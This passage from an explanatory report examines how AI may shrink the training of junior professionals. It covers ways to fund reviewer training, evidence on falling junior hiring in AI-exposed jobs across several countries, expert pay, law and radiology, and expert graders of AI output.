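A shortage would also take years to appear. If employers stopped taking trainees today, the 800 already in training would supply 40 experts a year for another five years. After ten years, 800 experts would remain. If employers noticed then and started taking trainees again, the number of experts would fall to 600 before the first new ones were ready.

### Who could pay

If each firm pays to train its own reviewers, rivals can poach them. Training one reviewer costs $2 million, so a rival could offer her an extra $50,000 a year for her whole career and still save money. Firms are more willing to pay for knowledge that is useless to other employers. A platform has good reason to teach moderators its own rules, for example, but less reason to pay for their general education.

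Clients already paid for much of this training through their bills for junior work. They could keep doing so by paying $170 an hour for expert review instead of $120. But a client who cares mainly about price will choose a firm that charges $120 and hires people trained elsewhere. The higher rate could work for a few large clients who expect to need the same kind of expert for decades and can insist that juniors work on their cases.

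If trainees paid, each would spend $500,000 over five years for a one-in-four chance of becoming an expert. Few people could afford that, and those who could would not necessarily make the best reviewers. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could instead accept lower pay after training. If only the successful trainees repaid the cost of training everyone, each would owe $80,000 a year for 25 years, before interest. They would have a strong reason to leave unless the debt followed them to their next employer.

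Governments already pay for some professional training. In the United States, Medicare helps teaching hospitals pay for residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Garicano notes that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. If a junior's wage were $100,000, a 90% refund would cut her employer's net cost to $10,000. For a profession of 1,000 reviewers, taxpayers would pay $72 million a year.

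Public money makes most sense where reviewers protect people, such as patients, who have no say in whether firms train those reviewers. But employers could collect it for juniors who spend five years accepting AI output. To discourage this, a government could withhold part of the subsidy until the trainee passes a test without AI. In Ide's model, the number of junior posts can stay the same while the teaching gets worse, so subsidies should also favour posts with good mentors, although officials may find them hard to identify.

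A levy on every employer in a profession would fund those that train, so a firm that poached their trainees would still have paid its share. Garicano suggests that competitors could share the costs of a training consortium themselves, but firms that stayed out could still hire its graduates.

Charging the levy on expert reviewers would encourage firms to employ fewer of them. Charging it on all AI output, reviewed or not, avoids this. At three minutes an item, 1,000 reviewers check 32 million items a year. If that were all of the profession's AI output, a levy of $2.50 an item would raise the $80 million. If it were only a tenth, 25 cents an item would be enough.

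A levy seems best for law, because experts move easily between firms and clients can afford the charge. Hospitals have a stronger claim on public money, and platforms can reasonably pay to train their own moderators. Whoever pays has to guess at least five years ahead how many experts the profession will need. Training ten too many each year would waste up to $20 million annually, while training ten too few would leave the profession 100 reviewers short after a decade.

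## What hiring and pay show

If AI is taking over the work that beginners learn from, employers should be hiring fewer beginners. Experts should earn more, because their judgement becomes scarcer while AI makes the routine work around it cheap. Some years later, there should be a shortage of mid-career staff. There is a lot of evidence on hiring of beginners, some on pay, and almost none yet on mid-career shortages.

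### Young workers in AI-exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and splits them into five groups.

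Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed job groups fell by about 11%, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is 19%, which is how far young employment in the exposed jobs now falls below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

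Employers reduced young workers' employment in jobs highly exposed to AI by hiring less, not by firing more. Since 2022, young people in these jobs have become less likely to leave them. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve study, also finds few signs of layoffs. Fewer young people now move straight into these jobs from outside the workforce.

How people use AI matters too. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. For workers over 40, handing tasks over made no clear difference, and employment grew slightly faster where people used AI as a helper. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI replaces the work that beginners learn from and makes experts more useful.

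Other researchers compare companies instead of occupations. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) treat a company as an AI adopter if it has advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. Earlier versions of their paper, based on American CVs and job adverts, found that junior employment at adopters fell by roughly 8–10% relative to other companies within six quarters, while senior employment did not fall. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, study adopters in 41 countries. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), which appears to cover the same research, reports that senior jobs at adopters rose by 6.7% over five years and junior jobs fell by 3%.

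Companies choose whether to adopt AI, which weakens these comparisons. A company that already planned to employ fewer juniors may be more eager to buy it.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 and found no significant increase, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. This can be consistent with the losses in the payroll data, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of them, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. But a graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst and now manages a shop counts as employed without learning to check financial analysis.

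### Separating AI from other causes

American interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Many office jobs had gone remote. Any of these changes could have hurt young office workers even without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. This table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each factor.

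| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, mainly because AI can do little of the work in the jobs that rates affect most, such as construction. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office jobs.

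Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that the timing doesn't fit, because vacancies in the most exposed occupations began to fall long before ChatGPT. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI in the following six months, and a tool that few companies were using could hardly have cut their hiring. In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that interest rates affect employment overall but argue that they don't explain why beginners fared so much worse.

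A US Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), partly supports each side. It attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment to interest rates. It also finds that hiring of young workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, which interest rates don't explain. AI doesn't easily explain such a sudden drop either, because few companies had adopted it by then. The years since are better evidence for the AI explanation, because the gap kept widening after interest rates had come down, while AI was getting better and more people were using it.

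Pandemic over-hiring does not fully explain the fall in exposed jobs. Leaving out technology companies or computer jobs barely changes the result. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020 but had lost that lead by November 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below where they stood before the pandemic, whereas a correction for over-hiring would only have returned them to that level.

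Researchers disagree more about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work, perhaps because beginners are harder to teach remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied the method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link with AI. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in jobs that people can do remotely.

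Education is the hardest factor to interpret. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for degrees may also remove part of AI's own effect. We can't tell from these figures which is happening.

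A bigger worry is that the ADP sample may not represent the country, because it leans towards large companies and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 it shows a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed young workers, while the Census Bureau's national survey shows a gap of only two points, which could easily be chance. AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners at some large American employers, but the effect on the whole country could be much smaller.

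### What other countries show

Studies of job adverts cover more countries but usually lack data on who gets hired. *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026) summarises the International Monetary Fund's October analysis of about 40 million adverts in 19 Asian economies. Among jobs in the same country, industry and month, demand for those more exposed to AI fell by nearly 10% relative to the others, then stopped falling, even as AI progressed from hour-long tasks to day-long ones. In *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* (Liu, 2026), IMF economist Divya Kirti says employers still want people in these jobs but now want ones who can do more with AI.

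These adverts cover workers of all ages, so a steady total could hide a continuing fall for beginners. In a study of 110 economies, Ando and colleagues found that adverts for jobs exposed to AI fell after ChatGPT's release, but junior adverts didn't fall significantly more than senior ones. This is evidence against the idea that AI mainly replaces training work.

Results differ even within the United States. In a World Bank paper, Liu, Wang and Yu found that adverts for occupations in which AI could more easily replace the worker fell by 12% relative to equally exposed occupations in which replacement was harder. Researchers at the New York Fed, writing on Liberty Street Economics, found little sign that AI had caused a separate decline. On their measure, fewer than 10% of workers are in highly exposed jobs.

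Companies in France have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts since the end of 2022, especially in occupations exposed to AI, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. Fewer people are also leaving their jobs, and companies that use AI heavily employ about as many people as would be expected without it. This resembles the American pattern of slower hiring without layoffs.

The German evidence points more towards the economy. Arntz and colleagues found that young people's employment was slightly weaker in exposed jobs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German companies what they expected AI to do to their hiring over the next two years:

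| Expected effect of AI | Beginners | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Less hiring | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| More hiring | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Managers at companies with falling revenue were more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring of beginners (41.9%, against 28.5% at companies with neither steady growth nor steady decline). Struggling companies may be quicker to use AI to save money. Or managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, in which case their stated reasons for not hiring are poor evidence.

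The survey also included an experiment in which Rost and Stephany asked half the managers about routine beginners' work, such as simple research, and the other half about beginners' work that needs judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a five-point scale, managers were about half a point less willing to use AI instead of a new recruit when the work needed judgement. So a company might keep hiring juniors if it gave them harder work, though someone would still have to teach them.

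### Whether experts earn more

The evidence that experts' pay is rising because of AI is weak. In the payroll data, base pay has barely changed with exposure to AI at any age. Pay has risen slightly faster for older people who start new jobs in exposed occupations, but slightly more slowly for those who stay with the same employer.

Pay usually changes slowly, and base salary leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Experts could therefore be gaining in ways the data don't show. Alternatively, employers may not need more experts. Rost and Stephany had predicted that German managers would expect to hire more experienced staff because of AI, and found the opposite. However, the 6.7% rise in senior jobs at companies that adopted AI is evidence that employers do need more experts.

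### Lawyers

Most of these studies provide little evidence about lawyers or radiologists. Americans usually qualify as lawyers at 25 or later and as radiologists after 30, so the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data include hardly any lawyers or radiologists. Lawyers also rank fairly low on the measure of AI exposure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, while bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeepers rank high.

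The National Association for Law Placement reported that 93.4% of American law graduates in the class of 2024 had jobs about ten months after graduating, and that their median salary was $95,000. Both figures were the highest it had recorded. But large firms choose most of their recruits about two years before graduation. They chose many of their recruits from the class of 2024 in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If a firm cut its recruitment in 2026, most of the students affected would graduate in 2028, and the figures for that class would come out in 2029.

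Paralegals should feel the effects sooner, because firms hire them as needed and much of their work is searching, sorting and matching. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 376,000 paralegals and legal assistants in 2024 and projected almost no change by 2034, compared with 4% growth for lawyers. AI has improved a great deal since the Bureau made that forecast.

### Radiologists and the 2016 prediction

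In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that US training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was roughly 9%. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2024 that the health service had nearly 30% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed.

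Hospitals are short of radiologists because the number of scans has grown faster than the number of people to read them. This resembles the predicted shortage of experts, but AI can't have caused it by cutting off the supply of trainees, because training places increased.

AI can also increase the demand for experts by making their work cheaper. Suppose a lawyer takes two hours to review a lease and charges $600, and 100 people a year pay for it. AI halves the time, and she halves the price. If 250 people now want a review, her work on leases rises from 200 hours a year to 250. If only 150 do, it falls to 150 hours. When price and time fall by the same factor, total hours rise only if demand grows by a larger factor. That seems possible in law, where many people who need a lawyer can't afford one.

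Demand for scans is less likely to rise enough to make up for the time AI saves, because reading is a small part of a scan's cost. Suppose a scan costs $200, including $50 for the radiologist. If AI halves the reading time, the price falls only to $175, but patients would have to get twice as many scans to keep radiologists equally busy. A 12.5% discount surely won't double demand. Faster reading could still lead to more scans where patients are waiting because there is nobody to read them. Breast screening has less room for this, since programmes invite a fixed group of women. When AI cut readings by 44% in the Swedish trial, the programme needed less of radiologists' time.

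An ageing population and new uses for scans probably explain more of the growth in radiology than AI does. Radiologists also do much more than read images, which took up only 36% of their time in a study Mousa cites. If AI halved that time, it would save 18% of their working hours, and a 22% increase in work would use up the hours saved.

Radiology's experience is a good reason to doubt predictions that a profession will vanish as soon as AI passes its tests. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because most of the AI that hospitals bought in the past decade answered narrow questions about particular kinds of scan. The number of reviewers can also fall quickly when no law requires a qualified person, as in content moderation, where TikTok has cut its staff by 41%.

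### Experts who grade AI output

AI companies now pay lawyers, doctors and other professionals to write test questions, grade models' answers and explain what a good answer should contain. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians on HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) lists "AI trainers" among the occupations that AI is creating. It contrasts this with a slump in ordinary recruitment. India's top IT companies added a net total of only 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year.

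Mercor, one of the largest firms that recruit these graders, said in late 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total. Dividing the daily total by the hourly rate gives about 17,600 hours of work a day, as much as 2,200 people working eight-hour days. That is only about 35 minutes per contractor, so for most of them it must be a side job or occasional work.

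The average grading rate of $85 an hour would appeal to some professionals more than others. The median American lawyer earned about $151,000 in 2024, or $76 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. On the same basis, the average radiologist earns $260 an hour. Specialists can charge more than the average for grading, but a busy radiologist would probably want much more than $85 an hour to give up an evening.

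A junior doctor could learn from grading 50 answers about chest pain and then seeing how a cardiologist graded them. This would be useful practice, much like the simulated cases that training programmes could use. But AI companies are paying for judgement that people already have, so they have little reason to hire someone who doesn't have it yet or to spend five years teaching her. Graders also don't learn from what happens to patients, because the cases usually don't involve a real patient.

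So this market mostly uses expertise that hospitals and law firms have paid to create. At its present size, it takes very little of experts' time away from clients, patients or juniors. Its larger effect comes through the models that experts help train. If a few hundred lawyers teach a model to do the work of first-year associates, firms may hire fewer associates, which would leave fewer people to recruit as graders later. High pay for grading is also not good evidence that experts will earn more in the long run, because a developer has less reason to keep paying people to teach a model a task once it has learned it.

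### When a shortage would show up

In the earlier example of a profession with 1,000 experts, a shortage took years to appear even when employers stopped taking trainees altogether. Suppose they instead cut their intake by 19% at the start of 2023 and never restored it. Because training takes five years, the number of experts would stay at 1,000 until 2028. After that, about 32 new experts would qualify each year instead of 40, leaving 962 by 2033. A fall of less than 4% over ten years would be hard to notice, and a small change in retirement ages could hide it.

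The people whom employers didn't hire at 23 in 2023 are now 26, so a gap might already be appearing among workers in their late twenties. In the payroll data, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs has fallen behind employment in the least exposed jobs by five to seven points, depending on which companies are in the sample. Only the larger figure is statistically significant. The gap could mean that the people who weren't hired earlier have reached this age group, or that employers are also hiring fewer people in their late twenties.

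Ide notes that the studies don't yet follow affected juniors to their next jobs, so nobody knows how many still learn the profession elsewhere. Headcounts also don't measure whether someone who has spent five years approving AI drafts could have written them.

If a shortage develops, it may show up in pay before it shows up in headcounts. Employers would compete for people with about five to eight years of experience, whose pay would rise faster than that of beginners or senior staff. The people employers would have hired in 2023 would have reached that level between roughly 2028 and 2031. If AI has reduced the need for experts by then, pay at that level might not rise at all, even though fewer people had learned the job.
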